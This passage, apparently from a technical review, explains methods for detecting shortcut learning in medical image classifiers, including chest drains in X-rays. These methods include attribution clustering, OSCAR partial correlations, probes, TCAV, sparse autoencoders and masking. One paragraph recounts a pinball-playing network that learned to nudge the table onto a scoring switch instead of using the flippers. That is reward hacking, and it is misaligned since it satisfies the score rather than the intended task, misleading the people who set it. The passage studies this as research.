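This should discourage reliance on a text marker in the corner of the image. It does much less to discourage reliance on a chest drain, which crosses the lung and so falls inside the mask. Within the lung, the mask does not distinguish disease from scanner grain. Each cell in the last layer also draws on much more of the image than the patch beneath it, so a network could bring information about the corner into cells over the lungs. A lung-shaped map is weaker evidence in a later audit if developers have trained the model to produce such maps.

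### Clustering maps across a dataset

A shortcut may affect only some patients, so a few reassuring heat maps don't rule it out. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) makes this point about maps from **layer-wise relevance propagation** (LRP). LRP distributes the model's output backwards, layer by layer, among the neurons that contributed to it, until every pixel has a score and the scores add up to the output. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists LRP among the methods that can give different maps for two networks whose outputs are identical on every input. This is a drawback when checking which cues a model relies on, because two such networks rely on exactly the same ones.

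LRP has nevertheless produced some of the best evidence that maps can reveal a shortcut nobody suspected. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, examined two classifiers that were good at recognising horses, both trained on PASCAL VOC, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. The maps for a deep network highlighted the horse and rider, but those for an older type of classifier highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag naming their source. This suggested that the older classifier relied on the tag, and editing the pictures proved it. Cutting the tag out of horse pictures weakened the older classifier's decision but barely affected the deep network's. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the older classifier's answer from car to horse.

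The same paper used LRP on a network that had learned to play a pinball video game. During training, the flippers disappeared from its maps, which led the researchers to a case of reward hacking. When they watched the games, they found that the network was nudging the table so that the ball rolled back and forth over a high-scoring switch, without using the flippers.

Looking through maps one by one is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed Spectral Relevance Analysis (**SpRAy**) to sort them. It computes a map for every image in a class, and users normally shrink the maps to a small common size. It then builds a graph in which each map is a point and similar maps have strong links. Spectral clustering finds groups using the eigenvalues of a matrix derived from this graph, and a large gap between successive eigenvalues indicates how many distinct groups there are. A person then looks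 at the groups and decides what each one means.

For the horse pictures, SpRAy found four groups: horses with riders; hurdles and other riding equipment; source tags in upright pictures; and source tags in wide ones. It also revealed that the deep network recognised aeroplanes partly by the plain blue padding at the borders, which the researchers had added to make the photographs square. They had missed this shortcut when they earlier inspected maps for all 20 classes by hand. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output, which confirmed the shortcut.

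Later studies have mostly kept this method. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) scaled it up to larger datasets and called the choice of how many clusters to use critical. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025) applied it to brain scans, clustering both the scans and their attribution maps at a resolution of 2 mm. The shortcut comes from skull-stripping, a routine preparation step in which software removes everything but the brain from the image.

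SpRAy needs no labels for the shortcut, so it could in principle find a drain that nobody had thought to record. It works only if the shortcut produces a distinct spatial pattern in the attribution maps and a person recognises that pattern. A source tag in a fixed corner is an easy case. Drains are harder because their position varies, and so is a cue like the patient's sex, which has no obvious appearance in a map.

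### OSCAR: comparing three models

Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, published in December 2025, replace the person's judgement with a statistical test. Their method, **OSCAR**, tests whether a model relies on cues linked to one recorded attribute, such as sex. It uses three models:

- the audited model, which predicts the disease
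- a balanced model, which also predicts the disease but comes from training data in which the disease is equally common in both sexes
- an attribute model, which predicts the patient's sex from the same balanced images.

OSCAR computes an attribution map for each model on every test image, using Grad-CAM by default. It divides each image into regions, averages the map within each region and ranks the regions from most to least important. It then combines these rankings into one per model, using each region's median rank across all test images. If the audited model uses cues linked to sex, its ranking should resemble the attribute model's.

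The two rankings might also agree for an innocent reason. Both models may favour the middle of the image, for instance, as almost any chest model would. OSCAR therefore uses a partial correlation, which removes whatever the balanced model can account for:

ρ(A,S | B) = (ρ_AS − ρ_AB × ρ_SB) / √((1 − ρ_AB²)(1 − ρ_SB²))

Here A is the audited model, S the attribute model and B the balanced model, and ρ_AS is the ordinary correlation between the rankings of A and S. Achara and colleagues compute the same quantity by regressing the rankings of A and S on that of B and correlating the residuals. Suppose A and S correlate at 0.8, A and B at 0.5, and S and B at 0.4. The numerator is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, the denominator is √(0.75 × 0.84) ≈ 0.79, and the result is 0.76, so most of the agreement between A and S remains. If A and S each correlated with B at 0.9 instead, the result would be about −0.05.

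For the main chest experiment, the researchers built a strong shortcut into data from CheXpert, a large public set of chest films. The task was to detect pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lung. All but 50 of the audited model's 10,000 training images showed either a woman with an effusion or a man without one. On a test set with equal numbers in each group, worst-group accuracy was about 26% for ResNet50 and 35% for InceptionV3, two common network designs. The partial correlations were 0.90 to 0.92 for ResNet50 and 0.76 to 0.80 for InceptionV3, depending on how the researchers divided the image. As they raised the share of exceptions in the training data towards 40%, the partial correlation fell towards zero.

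A similar experiment on brain MRI scans from a large Alzheimer's study, divided into 95 anatomical regions, found a partial correlation of 0.89. The data were more limited in this experiment. The audited model's training set included only two women with Alzheimer's disease, and the researchers could not fully balance the reference model.

The chest experiment also illustrates the difference between encoding a property and relying on it. Achara and colleagues trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a property from a network's internal activations, to recover the patient's sex. Its AUC was 0.924 for the audited ResNet50 and 0.909 for the balanced one. Both networks therefore encoded sex about equally well, although the balanced one had far better worst-group accuracy. The partial correlation did distinguish the two networks, which is a good reason to prefer it to a probe for detecting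 reliance.

This is still a correlation between locations, so two models can rank the same region highly for different reasons. No step in the calculation changes an image to see what happens, and Achara and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational. They test significance by shuffling the regions 10,000 times, but neighbouring regions tend to have similar ranks and shuffling destroys that similarity, so the p-values are probably too small.

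OSCAR also maps the regions that contribute most to the partial correlation. In the chest films, these regions were widely spread. The researchers suggest that the shadow of breast tissue may be part of the reason, but warn that this human explanation may not match how the models work. When they used the maps to weaken the signals from suspect regions inside the network and strengthen the others, worst-group accuracy rose only from 26% to 30% for ResNet50 and fell slightly for InceptionV3. The same treatment raised it from 21% to 75% for a ResNet50 that classified hair colour in photographs of faces, where the shortcut was the person's gender and the useful evidence was elsewhere in the image. In a chest film, the evidence for sex and the evidence for an effusion may overlap.

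Any shortcut that the audited model shares with the balanced model drops out of the calculation. For example, the brain scans in this study were skull-stripped, and if that gave both models a shortcut unrelated to sex, OSCAR would treat it as part of the normal way to do the task.

### Grouping patients by shortcut pattern

One ranking per model can hide differences between patients. A follow-up paper, *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, August 2026), computes the partial correlation for each image separately. Each image gets a shortcut map, which marks the cells where the audited model agrees with the attribute model beyond what the balanced model explains. It also gets a task map, which marks the cells where the audited model agrees with the balanced model beyond what the attribute model explains. Non-negative matrix factorisation,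 a standard technique for breaking data into parts, then finds eight recurring patterns, which the researchers call shortcut groups, in these pairs of maps and measures how strongly each image shows each pattern.

On CheXpert, the shortcut patterns tended to lie around the breast shadow or below the lungs, while the task patterns lay over the lungs. The maps need careful reading because a cell also counts as shared if both models rank it lower than expected. Recognisable anatomy appeared mainly in cells both models ranked higher than expected.

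An auditor can use the groups to find likely mistakes. The researchers measured each group's error rate on half of the test images and used it to rank the other half by risk. For a vision transformer, a newer design that processes an image as a set of patches, the riskiest 20% of CheXpert images contained 57.1% of the errors, compared with 40.2% for a ResNet. The transformer was wrong on about a fifth of all images, so an auditor reviewing the riskiest 100 of 500 would find about 58 errors, compared with about 20 in a random 100.

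However, simply ranking images by how little the audited model agreed with the balanced one, with no grouping, did better, capturing 60.8% of the errors for the transformer and 43.0% for the ResNet. Ranking them by agreement with the attribute model captured only 27.8% and 25.1%, not far above the 20% expected by chance. The warning therefore came mostly from the audited model's departure from the balanced model's evidence, and little from any sign of sex itself. The comparison also omits an obvious, easy alternative, reviewing the images on which the model is least confident.

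Achara and colleagues then covered parts of the images to see whether the marked cells mattered. They masked 32 of the 256 cells in each CheXpert image, choosing those with the highest shortcut scores, those with the highest task scores, or a random set. The table shows the effect on overall accuracy and on the gap between the best and worst groups, in percentage points, when the cells came from the group-level maps:

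| Model (gap before masking) | Cells masked | Change in gap | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet (41.4) | shortcut | −5.9 | +0.5 |
| ResNet (41.4) | task | +5.4 | −4.0 |
| ResNet (41.4) | random | −5.7 | −1.5 |
| Transformer (36.9) | shortcut | −7.3 | +1.1 |
| Transformer (36.9) | task | +21.4 | −11.3 |
| Transformer (36.9) | random | +23.2 | −6.5 |

For the ResNet, masking random cells narrowed the gap about as much as masking the shortcut cells, so this comparison is not good evidence that the maps had located the shortcut. Masking cells chosen from each image's own map narrowed the gap by 11.8 points, compared with 2.1 for random cells, but the random result varied by about 8 points between trained models. The transformer's results are more convincing at the group level, but with its image-level maps, masking the shortcut cells widened the gap by 3.2 points.

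Masking also lowers accuracy regardless of which cells it covers, because a film with grey squares on it is unlike anything in the training data. When the researchers repeated the test with a much finer grid, random masks lowered the ResNet's accuracy by about 9 points, more than masking the task cells did.

They avoided this problem by leaving the image unchanged and reducing activity at the suspect locations inside the network. This narrowed the transformer's gap by about 13 points, while the same reduction at shuffled locations had no effect on average. This is better evidence that the transformer relied on information at the suspect locations. The ResNet's gap did not narrow.

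### What the comparison methods require

OSCAR and the shortcut groups both use reference models whose training images must all be labeled for the suspected attribute. Hospitals usually record a patient's sex, but someone may have to label drains by hand. Because both methods need these labels, they can test for a shortcut someone already suspects but can't find a new one. Achara and colleagues propose using other methods to suggest candidate attributes, then testing them one at a time.

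An auditor with those labels can already measure worst-group accuracy, which was very low in the chest experiment before anyone computed a map. OSCAR adds some evidence about the cause. If a model does badly on untreated pneumothoraces, they may be harder to see, but a high partial correlation with a drain detector would make it less likely that this is the only reason.

Both methods also need a balanced reference model, and training one requires enough images that go against the shortcut. The constructed set of 1,000 radiographs has only 40 untreated pneumothoraces and 40 drains without a pneumothorax. Balancing it into four groups of equal size, as in the balanced CheXpert set, would leave 160 radiographs to train on.

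## Concepts and features inside the network

Attribution maps score locations in an image, so they can't distinguish a chest drain from a lung edge at the same location. The network may still represent the two separately. Each layer turns its input into a list of numbers, called its activations, and later layers work from that list instead of the image. If one pattern in the activations tracks drains and another tracks lung edges, an auditor can test each pattern separately.

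### Probes

To build a **probe** for drains, an auditor collects radiographs with and without drains, runs them through the finished network, records the activations at one layer, and trains a classifier to recognise drains from those numbers alone. The network itself doesn't change. Most probes are linear, which means that they multiply each activation by a weight and add up the results:

p(drain) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·a + b)))

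Here a is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, w·a is the sum of their products, and b is a constant. If the probe works on new patients, the layer encodes the drain.

A probe can detect a drain in the network's activations even when the diagnosis doesn't depend on it. Suppose the last layer holds two numbers, one for the drain and one for the lung edge, and the network computes its log odds as −2 + 4 × lung edge. A probe will recognise drains perfectly from this layer, yet adding or removing a drain never changes the output. The balanced network in the OSCAR experiments, which still encoded the patient's sex, was similar.

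A failed linear probe doesn't prove that the information is missing. Suppose two activations have the same sign when there is a drain and opposite signs when there isn't. No weighted sum of the two can separate the cases, but their product can. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, a preprint from the interpretability company Goodfire, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found a case like this in a network that classified birds shown against land or water. To erase the background from one layer, they made the layer's average activations the same for both backgrounds. A newly trained linear probe then reached an AUC of only 0.59 at that layer, but a nonlinear probe stayed above 0.98, and linear probes worked again within two layers.

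### TCAV: does the output respond to the concept?

A linear probe only detects that a model encodes a concept, whereas TCAV can also measure whether the model uses it, as Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, point out. TCAV is short for testing with concept activation vectors and dates from 2018. An auditor who wants to test for drains would:

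1. collect radiographs with and without drains
2. record the activations at one layer and fit a linear classifier that separates the two sets, whose weights, scaled to length 1, give the **concept direction** v
3. take patients from the class of interest, such as those with a pneumothorax, and compute for each one the directional derivative ∇S(a)·v, which measures how fast the class score S rises as the activations a move slightly along v
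4. count the share of patients for whom the derivative is positive, which is the TCAV score
5. repeat all this with randomly chosen images in place of the drain images, and check whether the drain's score stands out.

Suppose a layer has only two activations, the drain direction is (0.6, 0.8), and there are five patients with a pneumothorax:

| Patient | Gradient of the score | Directional derivative |
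|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 1.2 + 0.8 = 2.0 |
| B | (1, 0.5) | 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0 |
| C | (1, −0.5) | 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 |
| D | (0.5, −0.25) | 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 |
| E | (−1, 0.5) | −0.6 + 0.4 = −0.2 |

Four of the five derivatives are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.8. This is some evidence that the model treats drains as a sign of pneumothorax if random directions mostly score close to 0.5, but not if their scores range from 0.1 to 0.9, as they easily might with so few patients.

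The score depends only on the sign of each derivative, not its size. Patient A contributes no more than patient D, although A's derivative is 20 times as large. In the toy pneumothorax model used earlier, the drain and the lung edge would both score 1.0, so an auditor could not tell from the score that the drain counts three times as much.

A more serious problem is that the classifier's direction may differ from the direction in which a drain changes the activations. A classifier will use anything that helps it separate the two sets of images. Suppose one activation equals the drain plus the film's exposure, and the other equals the exposure alone. The best way to detect drains is to subtract the second from the first, which gives the direction (0.71, −0.71), even though adding a drain changes only the first activation. If a model's output rises with exposure and ignores drains, its derivative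 along this direction is negative for every patient. Its TCAV score is therefore 0, which wrongly suggests that drains make the model less likely to give the diagnosis.

*Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) describes an alternative that amounts to subtracting the average activations without the concept from the average with it. In the exposure example, this difference of means gives the right direction, provided exposure is the same on average in both sets. But it also picks up anything whose average differs between the sets. In the constructed set of 1,000 radiographs, 80% of patients with a drain have a pneumothorax, compared with 5% of those without one. If a layer has one activation for the drain and one for the lung edge, the difference of means is (1, 0.75), or (0.8, 0.6) at length 1. A sound model that uses only the lung edge would then get a TCAV score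 of 1.0 for drains. To avoid this false alarm, the auditor has to choose examples in which pneumothorax is equally common with and without a drain.

The choice of direction also matters in practice. When Fel and colleagues trained classifiers to ignore the background in bird pictures, accuracy in the worst group was about 90% with the difference of means and about 80% with the weights of a probe fitted to the same images. This result doesn't show whether TCAV scores help people spot a shortcut.

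### Finding and correcting artefacts in four datasets

Pahde and colleagues use concept directions as part of a procedure called **Reveal2Revise**, which finds an artefact, represents it as a direction, corrects the model and tests it again. They applied it to four medical datasets, each with an artefact that they had added to images from one class:

| Dataset | Artefacts already present | Added artefact |
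|---|---|---|
| ISIC2019, skin lesions | band-aids, rulers, skin markers | black circle like the edge of a microscope's view, in 20% of melanomas |
| HyperKvasir, endoscopy | insertion tubes | timestamp, in 10% of diseased cases |
| CheXpert, chest films | pacemakers | extra brightness, in 10% of enlarged hearts |
| PTB-XL, heart tracings | none studied | static noise, in 50% of cases of one heart condition |

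To find the artefacts, the researchers clustered attribution scores, as in SpRAy, but for channels inside the network as well as for pixels. In a skin-lesion network, clustering the pixel maps revealed the black circle, which is always in the same place, but left images with rulers scattered because rulers can lie anywhere. Clustering the internal scores, with their positions removed, brought the ruler images together. This overcomes one of SpRAy's main weaknesses and should help with drains too.

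No single method worked for every artefact. The extra brightness on chest films was easy to find from the pixel maps but hard to recognise in a map of the network's channels. The static noise was so common among the affected heart tracings that those tracings didn't look like outliers. The researchers found every artefact they were considering, but they already knew what was there. A person still had to decide which clusters were artefacts and which reflected unusual but valid medicine.

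A handful of examples from a cluster is enough to fit a first concept direction v. Every other image then gets a score, v·a, and a person checks the highest-scoring images, corrects the labels and fits the direction again. Some of the highest-scoring images labelled as free of rulers or pacemakers turned out to contain them. An auditor could use this method to label drains without looking at every film, which would make worst-group accuracy and OSCAR much easier to compute. The auditor would have to try several layers, though, because directions for pacemakers worked in layers near the output and failed in early ones.

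One way to correct the model is to edit its activations as it runs:

a′ = a − λv

Here λ is large enough to bring the activity along v down to its average in clean images. This needs no retraining, but it can remove valid evidence that overlaps with the artefact. A "reactive" version therefore changes the activity only for images that meet a condition, such as appearing to contain the artefact. Another approach is to train the model further with a penalty on its sensitivity to v.

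The black circle had a large effect before correction. A ResNet50 trained on the altered skin images classified 87% of clean test images correctly, but only 28% when every test image had the circle. The share of other lesions it called melanoma rose from 2% to 85%. After the reactive edit, the ResNet50 models performed as follows:

| Dataset | Accuracy, clean images | Accuracy, artefact in every image | Distance of TCAV score from 0.5 |
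|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 87% | 60% | 0.07 |
| Endoscopy | 97% | 92% | 0.11 |
| Chest films | 81% | 76% | 0.30 |

The skin model improved a great deal but still lost 27 points of accuracy when the circle was present. Pahde and colleagues treat a TCAV score of 0.5 as showing no sensitivity to the artefact. By that measure, the skin model was the least sensitive of the three but lost the most accuracy, while the chest model was the most sensitive and lost only 5 points. Comparisons between datasets are rough, but a TCAV score near 0.5 does not guarantee that a correction has worked. Measuring accuracy on test images with the artefact added gives better evidence.

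### At which layer does a shortcut appear?

An auditor can also train a probe for the diagnosis at every layer to find an image's **prediction depth**, the earliest layer from which all the probes agree with the network's final answer. If the probes at six successive layers predict healthy, healthy, pneumothorax, healthy, pneumothorax and pneumothorax, and the network's final answer is pneumothorax, the prediction depth is 5. If images of patients with chest drains tend to have a different prediction depth from images of patients without them, the network may be using different evidence for the two groups.

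Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, looked for shortcuts with a related measure, the probe's average confidence at each layer, where confidence is the distance of the predicted probability from 0.5. They were following up work by Boland and colleagues, who had planted shortcuts in training images and found that uniform noise across the whole image showed up in early layers, while a red square showed up in later ones. A chest drain is also localised, so it should show up in later layers, like the red square.

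MedCLIP is a network trained on chest radiographs and medical reports. Pedersen and colleagues froze its image encoder and trained 17 probes to recognise pneumothorax, one after each of 16 blocks and one on the final output. The probes' confidence stayed low through the first 13 blocks. After that, it rose to between 0.35 and 0.41 for patients with a pneumothorax but stayed below 0.25 for those without. Among patients without a pneumothorax, confidence was higher for those with a chest drain. The researchers take this as consistent with a localised shortcut.

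The evidence is weak. Confidence also rose late in pneumothorax patients who had no drain, so these layers may simply be where signs of the disease become readable. The difference among patients without a pneumothorax is more suggestive, but their drain labels came from another network. The researchers examined five images by eye and found drains in three that the network had labelled as having none. The final probe's AUC was 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without, a much smaller gap than Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found for another network on images from the same collection.

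The probes may also have learned the shortcut themselves, because they were trained on films in which drains and pneumothorax tend to occur together. A probe that relies on the drain shows that MedCLIP encodes the drain, but not that MedCLIP's own predictions depend on it.

A second dataset, from a Spanish hospital, had films from two makes of scanner. The model's confidence rose early, at the third block, as Boland and colleagues saw with diffuse noise. But one of the scanners had imaged only four test patients with a pneumothorax, and its films also carried an "R" marker in the corner. Pedersen and colleagues concluded they could not tell whether the shortcut was diffuse or localised.

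### Features nobody named

TCAV and probes test only for concepts that someone has thought of. To find others, an auditor might check which images activate individual neurons. This often fails because a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is **superposition**, in which a network represents more properties than it has neurons by giving each property a direction that spans many neurons.

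A **sparse autoencoder** tries to recover those directions without labels. It rewrites a list of activations x as a much longer list z, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then rebuilds x from z:

z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The matrices W_enc and W_dec and the constants b_pre and b_enc are what the autoencoder learns. Each entry of z is a **feature**, and each column of W_dec is that feature's direction. If only two features are active, with values 2 and 1, the reconstruction is twice the first direction plus the second direction plus b_pre. Training minimises

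‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first part is the reconstruction error. The second adds up the sizes of the features, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets how strongly. Some newer versions drop the second part and keep only the k largest features. Researchers hope each feature will then have one meaning, such as "chest drain", but the formula doesn't require it.

*MedSAE* (Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues, 2025) trained a sparse autoencoder on MedCLIP, whose last layer has 512 activations. The autoencoder had 8,192 features, with about 16 active for a typical image, and it reproduced 98% of the variation in the activations. About 30% of the features never activated. To name a feature, the researchers showed MedGemma, a medical model that handles images and text, 15 images that activated it most strongly and 15 that activated it moderately, and asked what they had in common. They then gave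 MedGemma the description along with 30 images that activated the feature and 30 that didn't, and asked it to tell the two sets apart.

Guessing would be right half the time. Twenty-one autoencoder features with different descriptions scored above 70%, compared with only two of MedCLIP's original activations. The best feature, which MedGemma described as severe fluid in the lungs with trapped air, reached 82%. However, the autoencoder had 16 times as many candidates, and about 4 in 1,000 passed in both cases, excluding dead features. This comparison slightly understates the autoencoder's performance because the researchers had removed duplicate descriptions, and the full distribution of scores also somewhat favoured the autoencoder. Even so, very few features had names that an auditor could trust.

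MedGemma described one of the 21 features as severe right-sided pneumothorax with air under the skin and "multiple lines/tubes in place". An auditor needs to separate the disease from its treatment, but this description combines them. If the description is right, changing the feature would change both the intended signal and the shortcut.

Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) show in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* that good reconstruction is weak evidence that an autoencoder's features are meaningful. They trained autoencoders on networks' activations from CT and MRI images, including a network with random weights for comparison. Reconstruction scores for the random network ranged from 0.587 to 0.915, where 1 is perfect, and overlapped with the trained networks' scores. But classifiers that used the random network's features to identify anatomy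 reached AUCs of only 0.606 to 0.651, compared with about 0.91 for the trained networks' original activations.

Wesp and colleagues also used MedGemma to describe features, and a separate copy of it to pick the right description out of five. The second copy ranked the right description first for 83 of the 100 most coherent features in one network and 70 of the 100 most coherent in another, compared with 20 expected from guessing in each. The images came from a collection that excludes disease, and no clinician checked the descriptions. Both copies of MedGemma may also have made the same mistakes about what the images showed.

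### SemanticLens

Dreyer and colleagues' SemanticLens sorts a network's components into those that match expectations and those that don't. It works on neurons but can also handle sparse autoencoder features. For each component, the method collects the images that activate it most and crops them to the relevant part. It then passes the crops through a general image-and-text model such as CLIP, which places pictures and phrases with similar meanings close together. Averaging the results gives each component a position on a map of meanings, so a user can search for "ruler" and find the neurons that respond to rulers.

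To audit a model with SemanticLens, the auditor writes one list of valid concepts and one of spurious concepts. For a melanoma classifier, the valid list can follow the ABCDE rule that dermatologists use: asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and evolution. SemanticLens then finds each component's closest match on each list. A neuron with a similarity of 0.7 to "ruler" and 0.2 to "irregular border" would count as spurious. A neuron that matches nothing on either list counts as unexpected. SemanticLens also scores how much each component contributes to individual predictions, so the auditor can ignore spurious components that the model hardly uses.

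Dreyer and colleagues report that SemanticLens can check melanoma classifiers against the ABCDE rule and detect components tied to spurious correlations. The unexpected group is probably its most useful output for finding new shortcuts, because a shortcut that nobody has listed would end up there, but someone would still have to look through the group. The sorting also depends on how well the general model represents medical concepts. If that model represents a faint drain as similar to a lung edge, SemanticLens will classify a drain detector as valid.

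### A test on chest drains

Fel and colleagues combined several of these ideas to correct the drain shortcut in CheXpert. Their training set had 1,152 radiographs, one per patient. Half showed both a pneumothorax and a drain, and half showed neither, so the drain predicted the label perfectly. The validation and test sets each had 100 patients, with 25 for each combination of pneumothorax and drain. RAD-DINO, an existing network for chest radiographs, turned each image into 768 numbers. It stayed frozen throughout, and training changed only a linear readout that converted those numbers into a diagnosis.

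The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 12,288 features on RAD-DINO's output and kept the 120 features that best distinguished training images with a pneumothorax from those without. A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, then looked at the five radiographs that activated each feature most, with the active areas marked, and scored the feature from 0 to 10. It had no drain labels. The researchers ran this with two different prompts:

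- One prompt said that every pneumothorax patient in the training data had a drain, and asked whether the feature marked a tube. This selected 24 features.
- The other never mentioned drains and asked only whether the feature marked something that was not itself evidence of pneumothorax. This selected 38 features, 18 of which the tube prompt had also selected.

With the general prompt, the language model also picked out features for ECG leads, text burned into the film and the border of the image. This is closer to what auditors want, which is to find cues that nobody has named in advance, although the prompt helped by listing medical devices, text and borders as examples of spurious cues.

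The researchers then turned the selected features into a direction. They scored 600 radiographs by how strongly the features fired. Among the 300 patients with a pneumothorax, they paired the 120 highest-scoring images with the 120 lowest, and did the same for the 300 without. The average difference across the 240 pairs gave the main direction. They also tried adding other directions in which the pairs differed, to allow for drains on either side of the chest or at different angles.

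They then trained the readout with a penalty for relying on those directions. In the simplest version, with weights w and one direction v, training minimises

diagnostic error + λ(w·v)²

In this training set, the drain and the pneumothorax always occur together, so the diagnostic error alone does not favor evidence of disease over the drain. The penalty increases the training loss when the readout uses the drain. For a toy readout with weights of 3 on the drain and 1 on the lung edge, the penalty is 9λ, and training can reduce it to zero by moving all the weight to the lung edge. The readout then no longer relies on the drain, although the 768 numbers still encode it.

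| Training | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Normal, drain predicts the label perfectly | 33.3% |
| Balanced data | 56.0% |
| With penalty, direction from drain labels | most of the gap closed |
| With penalty, directions from the language model's features | matched or exceeded the balanced result in several versions |

The researchers computed a reference drain direction from labelled images. Together, the eight directions built from the language model's choices captured 0.98 of its length, while eight random directions out of 768 would capture about 0.10. This is strong evidence that the language model had found the drain.

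The accuracy figures are less convincing. Each test group has 25 patients, so one patient changes a group's accuracy by 4 points, and the gap between 33.3% and 56.0% is about six patients. The 95% interval for 56% (14 of 25 correct) runs from about 37% to 73%. The averages cover three training runs, but repeating the training doesn't add test patients. The penalty probably helped, but the claim that it did better than balanced data has little support. Even 56% is low, because guessing would get about half of each group right.

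The procedure also used more drain labels than its description as "autonomous" suggests. The researchers used them to balance the pool of 600 radiographs and to choose the number of directions and other settings by worst-group accuracy on the validation set. A hospital without drain labels could do neither. The preprint is a company's report on its own method, so an independent replication with a larger test set would be valuable. Testing the method on an encoder that isn't frozen would also be useful, because most clinical networks are trained throughout.

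### Shortcuts without a single location

In the CheXpert experiment, eight directions worked better than one. Fel and colleagues suggest that either the drain varies too much for a single direction to capture or the language model had found several cues. Either way, an auditor who removes one direction and sees no change can't conclude that the model ignores drains.

The features a sparse autoencoder finds also depend on its settings, so an auditor cannot treat them as a fixed list. Wesp and colleagues tried 32 settings for each network, and for one network their measure of how far features had a single meaning ranged from 0.036 to 0.394. An auditor who chose another setting might therefore get a feature that mixes drains with something else, or no drain feature at all. Renzulli and colleagues found that the names given to features depend on which images the naming model is given. Training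 a network against a probe can also make that probe unreliable, because the network may come to encode the information in a way the probe doesn't detect.

Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, show that a suspicious-looking component can still be hard to interpret. A vision transformer contains many attention heads, each of which controls how much information one patch of the image takes from the others. The researchers examined all 144 heads of a transformer on 200 chest radiographs and found one that focused heavily on text in the top left corner. On the first film, 34.6% of its attention went to a single patch of text, compared with 0.5% under an equal split across patches.

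The attention head focused on the corner in 123 of the 200 films. When the researchers replaced the text there with realistic tissue texture, the head's attention to the lungs rose by a factor of 1.52 in those films and hardly changed in the rest. So the head responds to the text, but it can't have developed as a medical shortcut, because the transformer had been trained only on everyday photographs. It may respond to any small area of strong contrast.

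They then switched off the same head in a transformer trained to diagnose chest films. The diagnosis changed for 4.9% of the films in which the head had focused on the corner and 5.2% of the others. Switching off two more heads raised these figures to 9.8% and 11.7%. If the diagnosis had relied on the text through these heads, the films with corner text should have been affected more.

Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that the shortcut is real but spread over other heads they had not identified. That is possible, but the result would be the same if the network encoded the text without relying on it. Switching off heads can't distinguish these explanations unless someone finds all the heads involved. A more direct test is to remove the text from the film and see whether the diagnosis changes. Muhumuza and Kalenzi also say that training on chest films may entrench the behaviour, but the number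 of films in which the head focused on the corner rose only from 123 to 125.

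## Editing images to test what changes the answer

An auditor who suspects that a model relies on chest drains in X-rays can edit the drain in an image and run the model again. If the edit changes nothing else, any change in the output shows that the model relies on the drain. With attribution maps and probes, the auditor has to infer reliance from indirect evidence, such as a highlighted region of the X-ray or a pattern in the activations.

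The toy pneumothorax model shows the difference. It gave the untreated patient a probability of 27%, and the attribution map looked reassuring. Pasting a drain into the same film raises the probability to 88%, although the lung is exactly as it was. The effect of the edit on the log odds is

Δ = logit f(x with drain) − logit f(x without drain)

which is 3, the drain's weight, for every patient. For a model that reads only the lung edge, it would be 0.

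It is hard to edit one feature of an image without changing anything else. Pasting in a drain from another patient's X-ray also brings in a strip of that patient's chest, and a black box over the lungs is something the model has never seen. Researchers have tried edits ranging from blacking out part of the film to having a generative model repaint it, and each can go wrong in a different way.

### Hiding the region that should matter

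**Masking** hides part of the image. If a model can still diagnose pneumonia after someone has blacked out the lungs, it must be using something else. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025), in *Mask of Truth*, tried this on 93,203 chest films from PadChest, a Spanish collection. The films had labels for five conditions: pneumonia, pneumothorax, pleural effusion, an enlarged heart and atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung). The researchers made five versions of the collection:

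- full films
- films with the lungs blacked out along their outline
- films with a black rectangle over the lungs
- films showing only the lungs, cut out along their outline
- films showing only a rectangle around the lungs.

The rectangles are there because a lung-shaped black hole would still show the lung's size. They also cover nearby structures such as the heart.

Sourget and colleagues trained separate networks on each version and tested them on all five. Networks trained and tested on films with a rectangle over the lungs still had an AUC of at least 0.74, with the lowest for pneumonia. A simple model given only the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray beam scored 0.60 for pneumonia, so the networks had used information beyond those three facts.

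As with the knee X-rays that predicted beer drinking, this shows only that the images contain information a network can learn. To find out what ordinary networks rely on, the researchers tested the networks trained on full films with masked films. For all five conditions, these networks did better with the lungs hidden than with only the lungs visible. When the films showed only the lungs, cut out along their outline, the networks performed close to or below chance for pneumonia, effusion and atelectasis.

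That is worrying, but the comparison makes the networks look slightly worse than they are. A film with the lungs removed keeps more of the original pixels than a film showing only the lungs, so it is closer to the training data. Removing the lungs also leaves some real evidence visible, because an effusion collects around the lung and part of it may lie outside the mask's outline.

As a check, a radiology resident with five years' experience read 75 films, masked and unmasked. In the films with hidden lungs, he found two of the 35 cases of the conditions, and one of those was an enlarged heart that the mask had left visible. He was only one reader, but his result makes it unlikely that the masked films still showed the ordinary signs of disease.

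### Why the glaucoma model looked clean

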